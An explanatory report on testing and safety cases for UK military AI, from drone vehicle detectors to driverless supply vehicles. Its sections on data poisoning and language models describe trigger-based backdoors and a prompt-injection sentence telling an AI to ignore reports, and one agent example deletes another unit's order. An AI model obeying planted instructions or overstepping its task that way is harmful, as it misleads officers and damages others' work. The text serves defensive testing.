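The result holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Suppose that 15 of the 299 buses appeared in snow, and that the software misidentifies one bus in ten in snow but none in other weather. Its error rate across this mix of conditions is 0.5 per cent, and it has a 21 per cent chance of identifying all 15 buses in snow correctly. If the brigade then deploys in January snow, the error rate will be 10 per cent. To support the 1 per cent claim for every combination of four seasons, three kinds of terrain and two cameras, the team would need 299 trials for each of the 24 combinations, or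 7,176 in all.

The assumption fails when an enemy chooses the conditions. The software might miss tanks only under one pattern of netting, which covers one tank in 5,000 in the verification footage. The team could well run 2,995 trials without a miss and correctly conclude that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent for that mix of tanks. If the enemy then discovers the pattern and puts it on every tank, the miss rate becomes 100 per cent.

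### At the edge of the domain and beyond it

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to test across the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. If a drone is approved to fly up to a height of 1,000 metres, testers should fly it at 950 and 1,000 metres as well as at 500. They should also combine limits, for example by flying at maximum height at dusk, because the model may handle each condition separately but fail when they occur together. The team should then provide evidence that it tested enough, such as a measure of how much of the domain the trials covered.

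Teams must also show that the system behaves safely outside its domain. A drone can drift into fog or over a town within minutes, and the model may keep labelling vehicles with as much confidence as before. The system therefore needs a way to detect the change, such as an altimeter, a light meter or software that compares incoming images with the training images. Testers must also check that this detection works.

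Once the system has detected the change, it needs a suitable response. The MOD mentions two options, to "fail safe" or "fail operational". The drone software could fail safe by withholding its labels and alerting the analyst to watch the video. A system that warns of incoming missiles may need to fail operational, which means carrying on at reduced performance, because the people it protects could die if it shut down.

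### Deception, data poisoning and sensor interference

Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, which alter what a sensor records, but what deceives a model may differ from what deceives a person. A model might mislabel an object because of a painted pattern that an analyst would barely notice, or mistake a crude decoy for a tank when no analyst would.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants altered or wrongly labelled examples in the training data. If the poisoning makes the model worse at everything, ordinary tests have a good chance of catching it. A model that works normally until a particular mark appears in the image is much harder to catch. If the verification data does not include that mark, testers could run 29,956 trials without a failure and still miss the problem. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires teams to secure the data used in development as well as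 the finished system, and to tell whoever owns the risk about any known weakness that remains.

Sensor interference corrupts the input while the system is running. Strong light can blind a camera, jamming can break up a video link, and false satellite signals can make a drone report the wrong position. The model may then label a vehicle correctly but place it in the wrong village. The input can also be wrong without interference. Cole and Wilkinson refer to allegations that the American strike on an Iranian school relied on out-of-date data, after an algorithm reportedly identified the target. A test that measures only how well a model processes its input would not detect that the input itself was wrong.

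A technical red team looks for such weaknesses by acting as the enemy. It might test different paint, netting and decoys on a range, degrade the video link, or try to slip bad examples into a copy of the training data. Teams with full access to the model can use its internal calculations to guide the search, while those that see only its outputs must use trial and error, as many enemies would. Red teaming also has a wider meaning in defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) covers structured challenge to an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions, which could help a project team but does not test a model.

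Red teamers look for failures on purpose, so their results do not give a failure rate. Five successful attacks in a week prove that weaknesses exist, but do not show how often a real enemy would find them. A week without a successful attack is even harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or the attackers may have lacked skill, time or imagination. The report to the approver needs to include what the team tried, for how long and with how much access. After the developers fix a weakness, the red team should try variations on the attack, since a model retrained to recognise one pattern of camouflage netting may still miss a slightly different one.

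### Synthetic data and simulation

Real trials are slow, and some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to stage. A simulator can produce 2,995 buses in an evening, in any weather, but the test results then apply only to simulated buses. Somebody still has to show that real buses would give the same result.

The Ministry of Defence advises teams to validate synthetic data "from the perspective of the AI", because a model may respond to features that people do not. For example, a graphics program might draw every tank with slightly sharper edges than the field behind it. The model could learn to identify tanks by those edges, do very well on other synthetic images and then fail on real tanks. Soldiers asked to check the images would not catch the problem, because the images would look realistic to them.

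A better check is to recreate real scenes in the simulator and run the model on both versions. If the model makes the same mistakes in both, the team has some reason to trust the simulator for similar conditions. High scores in simulated snow are weak evidence of performance in real snow if the simulated snow causes far fewer errors. The simulator is also limited to enemy tactics that its designers have thought of.

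Simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that none exist. A team can run tens of thousands of simulated flights, pick out the few dozen worst and use its limited time on a test range to recreate them. Under JSP 936, the team must also analyse any difference between the test environment and the final system, including a change of computer. A model that keeps up with live video on a laboratory machine may fall behind on a drone's small processor.

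### Trials, ranges and the Model Arena

British defence has long experience of testing equipment, but less of testing AI. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, describes an in-house Experimentation and Trials Unit that the MOD uses for tests in realistic environments. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, tests equipment at 16 MOD sites under a long-term agreement. Its work led to Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft teamed with an autonomous one. Such a demonstration is valuable to engineers because it proves that a system can work, but it does not show how often the system fails.

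Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that defence had "pockets of excellence" in assessing safety and performance, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". Some organisations lacked the infrastructure for continuous testing, particularly in environments representative of real use. The interviews also covered policing and the intelligence agencies, so they are weak evidence of how widespread the problem is within defence. However, they are consistent with the MOD's 2025 finding that its organisations were short of qualified people.

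Field exercises add some of the realism that a range lacks, such as tired soldiers and poor radio links. In its June 2026 letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) called for AI in all major exercises, with someone recording the lessons. Exercises can also supply data for later models, which was the aim of the trial that Dstl, the MOD's laboratory, described in *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* (2025). They are less useful for isolating the cause of a failure. If drone software misses a tank, the cause could be the model, the camera, the weather or an operator's wrong setting, and there may be no time to repeat the flight.

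The AI Model Arena lets the MOD compare models before it spends time on such trials. The Defence AI Centre developed it with Advai, a British company that tests AI, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025), the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. It runs the same tests on every model under normal, edge and adversarial conditions (Advai, 2025). This makes its scores easier to compare than suppliers' own figures, which may come from different data and count different things as errors.

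The UK Ministry of Defence expects the Arena ultimately to provide "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time, but successful models still face more comprehensive tests before deployment, according to the same announcement. The more modest role is more plausible because, as Karner and colleagues point out, it is difficult to test AI that forms part of a vehicle or a larger network in such a competition. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post from the Central Digital and Data Office, makes a related distinction between model evaluation, which measures the quality of the model, and system testing, which covers everything around it, including the infrastructure and interfaces. For example, a vehicle detector with an excellent evaluation score can still fail in service because its labels reach the map 30 seconds late.

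Competitions also tend to overstate the winner's accuracy. If 100 models, each with a true error rate of 5 per cent, take a test of 200 images and their errors fall at random, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one model makes three errors or fewer. Its measured error rate would then be 1.5 per cent or less. The MOD would pick that model and then find it was no better than the rest. Testing the leading models again on fresh data would largely correct for this.

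The Arena's competition for drone swarms has several stages. In September 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published a notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, inviting suppliers to enter models that detect military objects, for use on autonomous drones in land operations. The first stage ran from 16 September to 11 October. Successful suppliers were then to work with military users for just over two weeks, on increasingly representative data, before a further stage in early 2027. The MOD appears not to have published any results from the Arena by early December 2026, so outsiders do not know how many models have failed or how far scores fall under adversarial conditions.

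Someone also has to interpret the test scores. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the MOD has not historically given its procurement staff the technical expertise to evaluate AI models. A buyer without that expertise might choose a model that scores 96 per cent over one that scores 94 per cent without asking whether the difference is due to chance or whether either model fails in snow.

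### Records of what the tests found

A model card is a short standard record of a model's purpose, data, test results and known weaknesses. The Defence AI Centre included a template for one in its 2026 *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's law firm guide to the handbook, explains that teams also need data cards and system cards, because a model card alone does not show the risks of the system around the model. The handbook provides checklists and other resources for testing, deployment and monitoring, and treats assurance as a repeating cycle. Its guidance on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

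These records matter most when someone wants to use a model for a new purpose. Before the headquarters connects the archive model to live video, JSP 936 requires the risk owner to have enough information about the model's assumptions, errors and weaknesses to understand the danger. A careful headquarters would halt the plan at once if the model card read "tested on daylight footage, summer only, no adversarial tests". A card that nobody updated after the last two rounds of retraining could do more harm than no card.

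### Monitoring and retraining

A model that passed its tests can become less accurate without any change to its code because the world around it changes, which is known as drift. The enemy may buy new lorries or repaint old ones, crops grow, and a replacement camera may produce slightly different colours. The Ministry of Defence requires monitoring of both the system's operating conditions and its performance. The conditions are easier to monitor, since an altimeter or a weather report can show that a drone has left its approved domain.

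Performance is much harder to measure in war because users often do not know the right answer. An analyst may look again at a vehicle the software has marked as a tank and discover that it is a tractor, but probably nobody will look for a tank the software failed to mark. Monitoring that relies on users' corrections therefore picks up false alarms but overlooks most misses. To estimate the misses, somebody has to search a random sample of the footage in which the software found nothing, which uses some of the time the software was meant to save.

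A decline in accuracy also takes longer to detect with small samples. If analysts check 20 random outputs a week and the error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, there is a 54 per cent chance that they see no errors in the first week. After five weeks they have a 95 per cent chance of having seen at least one, but that chance would have been 63 per cent at the old error rate, so a single error is weak evidence that the rate has risen. A headquarters that needs to notice such a change within days must check hundreds of outputs or look for indirect signs, such as a sudden fall in the number of vehicles that the software reports on a familiar road.

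Engineers usually respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data, which can cause it to lose earlier abilities. They call a severe loss "catastrophic forgetting". After an update, the MOD requires tests of both new and existing behaviour. Regression tests check existing behaviour by repeating earlier trials to see whether anything has got worse. The best method is to run the old and new versions on the same footage and examine every disagreement, because an unchanged average can hide losses offset by gains elsewhere. Users must also take part in testing after retraining, because a change that improves the model's score may confuse people used to its mistakes.

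Strictly speaking, a retrained model is a new model, so 299 clean trials of its predecessor do not count towards its own testing. A team that retrains weekly would need 299 new trials a week to keep making the same claim. If the team reuses the old footage each time, developers will gradually fit the model to that footage, and the regression tests will become too easy. The team therefore needs a steady supply of fresh verification data and a way to test close to where the forces operate. The UK government ran a £1 million competition, with a deadline in January 2026, for ideas on deployable test equipment and on making the regulatory side of testing easier. The competition's budget is small compared with the £5 billion that the MOD plans to spend on autonomous systems.

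### What Ukraine's battlefield data adds

The August 2026 agreement with Ukraine gives Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's platform for training military AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), the platform's data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors and covers tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports more than 5 million annotated frames, plus other sensor data. The MOD has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, especially in technology that works when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable.

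Footage like this would be hard to obtain on a British range because it shows real camouflage, damaged vehicles, winter mud and an enemy who is trying to hide. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites Ukraine's Defence Ministry as reporting that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. This is some evidence that the data is valuable and that the systems are useful at a very large scale. But the 70 per cent figure is not a detection rate in the sense a tester needs, because nobody can count the targets that everyone missed. It also does not show how often the systems mark something harmless as a target.

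If the Army retrained the drone software on Ukrainian footage, the results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles found on open farmland | 95% | 95% |
| Military vehicles found in snow | 60% | 88% |
| Military vehicles found under netting | 45% | 80% |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly marked as military | 2% | 5% |

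The gains in snow and under netting are large. The rise in false alarms could come from pick-ups and vans, which soldiers near the front use for transport. A model trained on this footage may treat every pick-up as a military vehicle, including those on an Estonian road in peacetime. With 1,000 civilian vehicles a week, it would produce 50 false suggestions instead of 20. If analysts still rejected 19 in 20, an average of 2.5 a week would reach the commander instead of one, and the team would have to reassess the project's risk rating.

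The Army would therefore have to retest the software on civilian traffic where it plans to operate, using its own cameras and flying heights. It would also have to test the software on vehicles that are rare in Ukraine but common among British and allied forces. Both sides in the war use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so even a model that identifies the type correctly may not show whose vehicle it is.

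Ukraine's conditions on access to the data also affect testing. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect its troops, and Livingstone reports that British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download it. The delay matters much more for learning this month's camouflage than for learning the shape of a tank. Testers could measure its effect by training a model on footage up to June, for example, and testing it on footage from July, August and September. How quickly the model's score fell would show how often it needs retraining. The ban on downloads may also make it harder for the MOD to meet its own rule on controlling versions of training data, unless Ukraine keeps a fixed copy of each model's training data.

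Whether a model trained on data from one country will work in another is already an issue in the first pilot projects. One of them combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the project was about to start at a British defence site, to protect bases from protesters and from hostile actors gathering intelligence. British soil, traffic and wildlife will produce different vibrations from those on a battlefield, and protesters may not move like soldiers. The operators would want to know how often animals set off the alarm each night as well as how many intruders the system detects.

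The two governments could work on these problems under the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), which names joint assurance as an area of co-operation, along with research on AI assurance and synthetic data. The declaration is not legally binding and does not set out any tests.

### Language models and AI agents

The drone software receives only images from a known camera, whereas a language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible inputs that are 20 fragments long, and a staff officer may paste in an entire report. A team can define the model's operational design domain by task and user, for example summarising supply reports in English for a brigade headquarters, since limits such as a maximum height or a list of seasons do not work for text. Testers can then sample real requests of that kind and add difficult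 ones, such as requests to summarise reports that contradict each other or have a page missing.

Marking the answers is also difficult. A summary can't simply be marked right or wrong like a vehicle label, because it can omit a crucial warning even if every sentence in it is true. Before the test, experts can list the facts that a good summary must contain and the mistakes that would be serious. The arithmetic of trials then applies again, so summarising 299 varied reports without a serious mistake supports a claim that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1 per cent for similar reports. Models can also give different answers when a request is repeated or rephrased. Testers should therefore try each request several times and in different words, but count repeated attempts at one report as a single report towards the 299.

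Deception is easier to attempt when a model reads text, because the attacker can write it in plain language. An enemy could plant a sentence in a public document that tells any AI reading it to ignore reports from a certain area. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction from its user, its summary will be wrong, and the officer who reads the summary may have no reason to suspect it. Testers can hide harmless instructions in a sample of documents and count how often the model follows them. As with tests of camouflage, the result covers only the tricks they tried.

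An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or ordering systems. Small errors accumulate over these steps, so an agent that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, with no chance to correct itself, has only a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. A good test therefore runs the whole task. It examines the steps the agent took as well as the result, because an agent could deliver the right spare parts on time after deleting another unit's order. Testers need a closed copy of the real systems, often called a sandbox, in which such a mistake does no harm. The Ministry of Defence proposed sandbox environments for users in its June 2026 letter.

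*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a civilian framework for government teams, covers generative and agentic systems as well as older rule-based software. In defence, JSP 936 applies the same testing duties to a language model as to a vehicle detector, and requires measures that limit what a system can do. For an agent, these limits can be easier to test than its judgement. Testers may never sample enough situations to show that an agent would always place sensible orders, but they can check thoroughly that separate software blocks any order above £10,000 and any message to an address outside the MOD.

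## How test results become a case that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In the last section's example, 299 trials without a failure supported a claim about buses on the roads where the team had filmed them. To make a safety case, someone still has to argue that the result applies to next winter's deployment and that nothing else about the system is likely to kill people.

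*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes stop the vehicle within 27 metres". The evidence might be a table of measured stopping distances. The argument connects the two, so here it has to explain why distances measured on a test track in June should hold on wet gravel in November. People writing safety cases can easily leave out the argument, because a claim and a table of results look convincing without it.

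### A small case for a driverless supply vehicle

Suppose the Army wants a driverless vehicle to carry water and ammunition along 20 km of gravel road from a depot to a forward position. The figures here are invented. The top claim is that the vehicle is safe enough to make the trip in daylight, without an escort, at up to 40 km/h. The main danger is that it runs someone over.

At 40 km/h the vehicle covers 11.1 metres a second. If its computer takes half a second to react and the brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it travels 5.6 metres before braking and 20.6 metres while braking, or about 26 metres in all. The engineers therefore want it to detect people at 30 metres, and they support the top claim with four smaller ones:

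| Claim | Evidence | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people at 30 metres | 3,000 independent approaches to volunteers, with no misses | The volunteers all stood upright in ordinary clothes |
| The vehicle stops within 27 metres of detecting someone | 200 braking runs with a full load, on wet and dry gravel | The brakes and tyres were new |
| The vehicle notices when it leaves its approved conditions, and stops | Trials at dusk and in artificial fog | Real fog may be patchier |
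| An outsider cannot take control of it | Two weeks of attempts by a red team, without success | An enemy may have more time |

The first claim is the weakest. There were enough trials, but they provide almost no evidence about soldiers near a forward position, who wear camouflage and lie down under fire, or about a wounded soldier lying in the road. Another 30,000 approaches to upright volunteers would support a better figure but would not narrow this gap. Good brakes do not help either, because the vehicle brakes only for people it has detected.

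The team could run new trials with people lying down and in camouflage. It could also limit the vehicle to 15 km/h near the position, so that it would need only about 5 metres to stop. Even then, the team would be less certain of the whole case than of each claim in it. If it had 95 per cent confidence in each of the four claims, its confidence that all four were true could be as low as 80 per cent.

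### What the defence standards require

Defence Standard 00-056 is the Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) main standard for system safety. It used to prescribe specific processes. Its third issue, released in January 2005, instead required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence (Hamilton, *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*). This flexibility is useful for AI because engineers have not settled on one process that makes a learned model safe.

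The current version of Part 1, Issue 8 of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires contractors to use diverse evidence, so that one faulty test does not undermine the whole case. They must also use methods that can find counter-evidence, meaning evidence that the system does not meet a safety requirement. When an autonomous system behaves unexpectedly, engineers have to analyse the behaviour to decide whether it supports the safety case or is counter-evidence. If the supply vehicle swerves on an empty road, it may have avoided a hole or reacted to something that was not there.

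The standard also ranks ways to deal with a hazard. Contractors should first try to eliminate it, then substitute something less dangerous, then control it through engineering, and only then rely on procedures and people. A radar that triggers the brakes therefore ranks above an instruction to soldiers to keep off the road. The contractor also writes a short command summary, if the contract requires one, to give the commander the assumptions and limits behind the safety case.

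The main change in Issue 8 was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements, to avoid commercial ambiguity. This makes it harder for a contractor to skip a requirement without anyone noticing, though the MOD and the contractor can still agree to remove or replace one if they record this in the contract.

A second standard, 00-055, covers software and programmable hardware. Its current version is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). The Defence Safety Authority's code for munitions, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), lists the standard's six objectives. In plain terms, engineers must:

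1. define what the software has to do to keep hazards under control;
2. preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them into smaller ones;
3. show that the software meets them;
4. find and reduce any hazardous behaviour;
5. have more confidence in these results where the software contributes more to the risk;
6. deal with the safety consequences of software that adapts.

The first five closely follow the software safety principles that Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York set out in 2013. The sixth concerns systems that change their own behaviour.

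Machine learning makes the second objective difficult because engineers cannot trace a requirement to a specific part of a trained model. Standard 00-056 allows them to argue instead that the model meets the requirement's intent, but its notes on machine learning do not describe what a good argument would contain. The Ministry of Defence also warns in JSP 936 that 00-055 covers machine learning but no other kind of AI, so a team using a rule-based planner may have to work out extra requirements for itself.

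More testing cannot fill the gap. The munitions code concludes that a rigorous development process is the only viable way to reduce hazards from bugs. For a learned model, that process must cover the data and training as well as the code.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

In 2021, the University of York published a method for this called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the safety argument, for which AMLAS provides a template. The supply vehicle's detector would go through the stages as follows.

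During scoping, the team starts from the safety requirement for the whole vehicle, which is to avoid hitting people, and decides how much of it the detector must fulfil. This depends on the rest of the design. For example, if a separate radar can also trigger the brakes, the detector may be allowed to miss more people.

**Requirements.** The team turns the detector's share of the safety requirement into something testable, such as missing fewer than 1 in 1,000 people at 30 metres, in rain and at dusk, whether standing or lying down. It must then justify how this target relates to the vehicle's safety. At ten frames a second, the vehicle moves about 1.1 metres between frames, so missing someone in one frame may be harmless if the detector finds them in the next. A limit on misses across several frames would better reflect the real danger.

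**Data.** The team specifies what the images must contain and checks that they do. AMLAS uses the same four tests as JSP 936 (relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy). The MOD took these from a 2021 paper by Rob Ashmore of Dstl, its laboratory, and two York researchers. At this stage, someone should notice that none of the images show a person lying in a road.

**Learning.** The developers choose a type of model, train it and record the reasons for their choices.

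During verification, people independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have not seen. If the model fails on images of people lying down, the team returns to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images or reconsider the requirement.

During deployment, the engineers install the model in the vehicle and check that it still meets its requirements with the real camera and processor. They also plan how to monitor it in service and what the vehicle will do when the model is wrong.

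AMLAS makes a team justify decisions that developers might otherwise make by habit, but it cannot ensure that the team thinks of everything. If nobody mentions casualties in the road at the second stage, the team could complete all six stages with good evidence and still have a dangerous detector. York also designed the method for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. That describes a detector well, but not a language model that plans supply runs.

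The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists AMLAS among the guidance applicants can consider for military aircraft. The authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, and suggests adding safety monitors built by traditional methods. On the supply vehicle, the monitor could be a short conventional program that brakes whenever the radar finds a large object ahead. Engineers could test and trace this program by ordinary methods, and the vehicle would depend less on the detector.

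### Who decides that the risk is low enough

British safety law allows some risk. The MOD's policy is to reduce risks to life until they are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The MOD must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. If a risk is tolerable, the MOD must follow good practice and keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

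Suppose fitting a second radar to every supply vehicle would prevent 0.05 deaths over the life of the fleet. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British government departments use, the radars are worth £100,000. If they cost £150,000, the MOD should probably still buy them, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit. If they cost £2 million, it could reasonably refuse. There is no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and for AI the estimate of 0.05 deaths may be little more than a guess. The Military Aviation Authority wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in such estimates.

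The contractor can supply the calculation, but under 00-056 only an "accountable person", someone with the authority to make executive decisions about safety, can judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the MOD, one accountable person is responsible for buying the vehicle and another for operating it. The second may need a separate safety case if the unit uses the vehicle differently from how the buyer expected. In military aviation, the person who accepts the operating risk is usually an Aviation Duty Holder, who is personally accountable for flight safety.

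The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) oversees these people under a charter from the Defence Secretary, according to the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). It is independent of the teams that buy and use equipment, but not of the department as a whole, because its staff work for the MOD and the minister who grants its charter also wants new equipment in service quickly. Parliament, by contrast, established the Civil Aviation Authority by law. The Health and Safety Executive, the civilian workplace regulator, provides some outside pressure, but it cannot prosecute the MOD for breaches of health and safety law. It can only issue a Crown censure, a formal record that it had enough evidence to prosecute if the law had allowed it.

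The MOD also has exemptions from some civilian safety law. Where an exemption applies, the Defence Secretary's policy is that the MOD's own arrangements should produce outcomes "at least as good" as the law requires, so far as is reasonably practicable. Standard 00-056 describes the same policy for activities overseas, where UK safety law does not apply. Contractors generally cannot use these exemptions and, unlike the MOD, can face prosecution.

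This commitment covers outcomes, so an auditor would need a civilian outcome for comparison. That is feasible for a driverless forklift in a depot, since warehouses record their accidents. The commitment means much less for a driverless vehicle carrying ammunition along a road under shellfire, because no civilian business does comparable work. The words "reasonably practicable" also allow the MOD to accept a worse outcome if matching the civilian one would cost too much.

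Ministers want lighter rules, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) asked in February for evidence on how to make regulation "as permissive and simple as possible". The Society of Maritime Industries, a trade body, complains that existing rules are prescriptive and were written for crewed vessels, and wants regulation based on risk and evidence. Its members would gain from faster approval, but the complaint is plausible for rules that assume a crew. It is less convincing as an objection to safety cases, because Defence Standard 00-056 has relied on argument and evidence since 2005.

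### No riskier than what it replaces

The "Globally At Least Equivalent" target from the section on testing can also simplify a safety case, because the team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. The Military Aviation Authority accepts the same principle for aircraft.

Suppose human drivers have one accident per 100,000 km on the supply route. By the rule of three from the section on testing, the driverless vehicle would need to drive about 300,000 km without an accident to show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. Ten vehicles each driving 100 km a day would take 300 days to cover that distance. As in the bus trials, a vehicle twice as safe as the human drivers would probably fail the test. Allowing for one accident would raise the required distance to about 474,000 km.

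These calculations assume that the Army knows the human accident rate. Suppose the figure comes from five accidents in 500,000 km. That record is consistent with true rates from about one accident per 308,000 km to one per 43,000 km. To be confident that the vehicle is safer than even the lowest of those rates, the Army would need it to drive more than 900,000 km without an accident. If nobody recorded the human drivers' accidents, the team must set a target on other grounds. More generally, Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with people or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified, which weakens any argument that it is "no worse than baseline".

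A peacetime baseline can also mislead if the vehicle will be used in war. Exhausted drivers without headlights on shell-damaged roads might have one accident per 20,000 km. The vehicle would then need to drive only 60,000 km in similar conditions without an accident to show that it was safer. Comparing wartime drivers with a vehicle tested in peacetime will make the vehicle look far too safe, and if the team compares peacetime drivers with a vehicle tested in war, it may reject a vehicle that would save lives.

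The total can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose crewed trucks on the route cause five deaths per million kilometres, four among soldiers in the cab and one among villagers. Driverless vehicles cause two deaths, both among villagers. The total has fallen by more than half because the cabs are empty, but the villagers' risk has doubled. The guidance behind ALARP includes a check on whether any group faces a relatively high risk, so the accountable person should see the figures for each group as well as the total.

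### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. Fuel and the duct had been close together in the Nimrod's design for decades.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had worked on the aircraft's safety case with the MOD's Nimrod team between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, criticised all three organisations in his October 2009 report. He said the case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but had given its customer the impression that the work was complete.

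He also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Like the error-free trials, that record was evidence only against a high rate of fatal fires, and the aircraft and its use had changed over the years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork.

A team could make the same mistake with the supply vehicle. The table of four claims looks complete because every row has evidence, so a busy official might approve it without asking what the volunteers were wearing. An AI safety case may be even harder to check than the Nimrod's, because nobody can find a detector's blind spot by looking at the model, whereas an inspector could have opened a panel on the aircraft and seen how close the duct was to the fuel system.

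Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more useful. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to encourage their authors to look for danger. His review also led to the Military Aviation Authority, now part of the DSA, and to the system of named duty holders.

### Do safety cases create confidence for good reasons?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thought they should try to show that it is unsafe. The Nimrod case supports her argument, although a team with the same attitude might have done equally poor work in another format.

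Defenders reply that people can be biased whatever method they use, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something specific to challenge. Many now list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, in the case itself. For the first claim about the supply vehicle, one defeater would be "a soldier in camouflage is lying in the road". Whoever writes the case must answer it with argument or evidence, or openly accept the doubt.

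Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees most often relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. Most preferred such methods to those that calculate a number for confidence in the top claim. Their caution has some support. According to the paper, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several numerical methods, but had little success or got implausible results.

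The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the interviews show what some experienced people do, but not whether their confidence is justified. It would be more useful to know whether reviewers can find errors planted in a safety case, or whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents. The effect on accidents is hard to isolate because industries that adopt safety cases often change other rules at the same time.

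Listing defeaters does not guarantee a good safety case either. A team that has answered nine out of ten may appear to have nearly finished, but the remaining one could be the most serious, such as a soldier in the road. The list can also include only dangers that its writer has thought of, which is a strong reason to use outsiders. The DSA's munitions code requires a body independent of the design organisation, with expertise in software safety, to evaluate the software.

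### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A civilian driverless car that can no longer interpret its surroundings should usually fail safe, by slowing down and stopping, rather than fail operational, by continuing to drive. JSP 936 requires teams to consider both options carefully where an enemy might push a system outside its approved conditions, but it does not specify which to choose.

In combat, both carrying on and stopping can be dangerous. Suppose mud covers the supply vehicle's camera while ten crewed trucks are following it. If it crawls on using radar alone, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it kills someone. If it stops on a quiet road, the chance is 1 in 100,000. But if it stops under artillery fire and blocks the trucks, the chance that someone dies might be 1 in 50. The safer choice therefore depends on whether the road is under fire, which the vehicle may be unable to tell.

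A failure of this kind occurred in the Falklands War on 25 May 1982, when two Argentine jets attacked the Royal Navy frigate HMS Broadsword. The ship's Sea Wolf missile system locked up while tracking them, and the crew could not reset it before a bomb hit the ship. Sea Wolf did not use machine learning, but the danger is the same for any defensive system that stops working when it receives input it cannot handle.

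An enemy can also exploit a cautious design. If the supply vehicle's safety monitor brakes for every large object, an ambusher can stop the vehicle with a cardboard box. Engineers could let it push through light obstacles, but it might then run over a casualty. Improving the detector's average accuracy cannot remove this conflict, so the team has to decide which mistake is worse in which circumstances.

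The way a safety case defines harm affects that decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely within the US Department of Defense, counts damage to a mission as a harm, along with injury to people. Standard 00-056 deals with operational effectiveness only where it creates a risk to life, so it should cover a late delivery of blood to a field hospital but probably not one of spare tyres. The American definition makes it harder to overlook the harm to the mission from stopping. It could also let a team excuse a dangerous vehicle by claiming a large benefit to the mission, so the two kinds of harm are best estimated separately.

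One solution is to let the commander choose between a cautious mode and a combat mode before each trip. The team would then need evidence for both modes and a rule about who may switch between them. It would also have to test what happens if the vehicle is still in combat mode when it drives home through a village.

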